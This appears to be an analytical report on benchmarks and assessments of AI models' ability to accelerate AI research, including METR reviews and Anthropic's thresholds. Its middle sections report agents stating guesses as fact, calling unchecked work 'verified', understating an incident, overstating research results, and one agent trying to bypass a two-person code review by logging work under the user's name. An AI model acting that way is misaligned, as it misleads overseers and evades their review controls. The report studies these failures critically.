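| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 69.61 |

Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 14%, but without the new test the difference would have appeared to be 64%. Over the longer term, Mythos 5's speedup is almost 18 times Opus 4's, an improvement far too large for the CPUs to explain. But a result that depends so much on one machine's CPU is poor evidence of skill with GPUs and no evidence of skill at sharding.

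Opus 4.8 scored low for a different reason. It usually did one more round of optimisation and then decided the result was good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's, so the average measures persistence as well as ability.

### What happened when the tests became too easy

Anthropic designed these tasks to rule out dangerous ability. A model that failed them almost certainly could not speed up AI research much, but passing them does not prove that it could. Mythos 5 scored above the highest human mark on every task except the compiler. The tasks could then no longer rule out dangerous ability, so Anthropic stopped relying on them. Anthropic did not run them for the next model, according to the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026).

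The change leaves more to human judgement. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR has a similar problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

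One newer test, CoBench, is much closer to an engineer's real work. The model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and must find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, perhaps because it ran shorter investigations. Anthropic's staff still found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work.

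Unlike a speedup score, CoBench tests diagnosis directly. ATTUNE kept most of its gains without logs or profiles, which suggests that an agent can find speedups by trial and error, but trial and error is less useful for explaining a past failure. A high CoBench score would not prove that a model could replace the staff either, because the test starts after someone has noticed a problem and does not require a new idea.

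### Why a model can pass and still be "well below" its colleagues

The September card rates Mythos 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This is compatible with the high speedups, because a speedup task provides most of what an employee has to work out alone. It comes with a stated goal, a timer to measure progress, and hidden tests to catch wrong answers, and a failed attempt does little harm. In ordinary work, the agent has to decide what to check and when to stop.

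Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and grouped the mistakes that a competent employee would not have made. In 41 uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or tested when it was not, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping.

In one case, an employee had just released a change and asked the model to watch for problems. The model reported no errors, but it had searched for only one kind, while 77,000 others built up under different names. When the employee investigated, the model underestimated the size of the incident by a factor of 20. In another case, the model described a rebuilt reporting program as "verified end-to-end" after checking only the code's structure, and the program failed as soon as the user ran it.

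A benchmark would have caught the second mistake immediately, because the grader runs the program. The agent would have received a zero, fixed the fault and submitted again, and the final score might not have reflected the mistake. On a large training run, however, a false report that everything is working could waste thousands of GPU-hours before anyone noticed.

In a third case, code changes by an agent needed approval from two people, while changes by a person needed only one. The agent tried to avoid the second review by recording its work under the user's name, but a permission check blocked it. An agent that does this needs supervision even if its code is excellent, and supervision takes up some of the time the agent saves.

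Mythos 5.1 took fewer reckless actions, partly because Anthropic had tightened its controls. It still presented guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that were not working. In one group of related problems, the most common was destroying its own work. Agents in InferenceBench similarly built good servers and then lost them.

These cases show what kinds of mistakes the models make, but not how the models compare with people. Anthropic chose the examples and used Claude to find them. It did not publish the same count for its human engineers, who also ship bugs and report untested work as finished.

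### Research without a quick score

METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. On a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun, the model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR thinks Anthropic may have trained the models specifically on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on two other tests, one of open-ended research and one of judging conceptual arguments.

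METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out frontier research projects that take several weeks. It expects feedback in much AI research to be scarcer and cost more than in these tests. A researcher might be able to afford only one large training run, for example, and would have to predict which idea will work. Mythos 5 had shown the same weakness in June, when it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

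Two outside studies tested research more directly. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but had already seen the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

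Fable 5 reached only 2% on InnovationEval, although it closed 82% of the gap to the human record on the speedrun's optimiser track. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the tests had different budgets and scales. But the speedrun could be won with variations on published ideas, while InnovationEval required something that was not in the literature the models knew, and their skill at running experiments helped much less there.

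Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This shows that an agent can complete a project's engineering and still produce research that experts do not accept. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, however, and newer models may do better.

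### How much faster does AI progress become?

Faster engineering speeds up research only in so far as engineering was holding it up. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time a project needs, and agents make it four times as fast:

overall speedup = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4) = 1.8

Even if engineering took no time, overall progress would be only 2.5 times as fast. The 60% is an assumption, but the calculation helps explain the gap between two estimates from Anthropic. In April 2026, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, while the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

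Other measures of output also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that Claude writes a large majority of the company's new production code and that research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

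Systems optimisation also helps in a second way, by getting more training out of the same chips. Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth makes it possible to express such a gain as time:

months of progress = 12 × ln(speedup) / ln(9)

| One-off gain | Speedup | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time | 1.01 | 0.05 (under 2 days) |
| ATTUNE's gain on Llama-3.1-70B | 1.26 | 1.3 |
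| The same tuned recipe, raised from 46% MFU to a practical limit of about 83% | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Saving one month is valuable to a company in a close race. But efficiency gains on a given chip run out, and doubling the rate of progress would take an extra ninefold gain (an illustrative figure) every year, so tuning well-optimised training runs can't sustain a doubling by itself. Some jobs have more room for improvement, such as ATTUNE's best MiniMax-M2 recipe, which still ran at only 9% MFU. Each new chip or model design also needs fresh tuning. Agents that build and run experiments for researchers probably have a larger effect.

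### Has Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

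If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. Whether the pace has really doubled is harder to establish. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest.

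Anthropic had looked at similar evidence in September and reached a different conclusion. It combines many benchmarks into one index. In April, Mythos Preview scored well above the previous trend on this index. Later models stayed about as far above that trend, so Anthropic interpreted the jump as a one-time event rather than the start of faster growth. But it acknowledged early signs of possible acceleration and said its measures would be slow to detect a recent change.

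METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, reports that in November the company again decided its model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9.

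Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic is right about either part of its policy, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Almost all the evidence is consistent with Anthropic's claim that its models can't replace its researchers. Its claim that they have not doubled the rate of progress is much less certain, and models could double it by making good researchers faster without replacing any.

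### Limits on testing the public model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with limits on help with frontier AI development, because it did not want to speed up other developers that might have weaker safeguards. The limits apply to work such as building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure or designing AI chips, so they cover a large part of the skill that systems benchmarks are meant to measure.

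At first the limits were invisible to the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and objected to a model silently giving worse answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this part of the launch damaging. For an evaluator, silent limits are worse than an open refusal because a deliberately weakened answer looks just like a lack of ability. A benchmark of distributed training is also far more likely to trigger the limits than average traffic.

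After protests from researchers, Anthropic changed the system by 11 June. Its apps now sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. In the standard API, which many benchmarks use, flagged requests failed with a stated reason unless the developer had chosen a fallback. Evaluators could then count the affected requests, so only tests from the first two days could have been affected without anyone knowing.

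It is unclear whether later models have the same limits. The Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe Fable's safeguards in terms of biology and cybersecurity, without confirming or ruling out limits on AI development.

METR reduced the problem by testing Mythos 5 and 5.1 before release instead of relying on Fable, and Anthropic's 69.61-fold speedup also comes from Mythos. Other groups' tests of Fable 5 need more careful interpretation. Fable 5 beat every other model in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so if any of its requests were blocked or redirected, the result understates its ability. It scored far below GPT-5.6 Sol in InnovationEval, and the limits may have contributed, but the score alone can't show whether they did. Publishing the number of refused and redirected requests beside each Fable score would resolve this.
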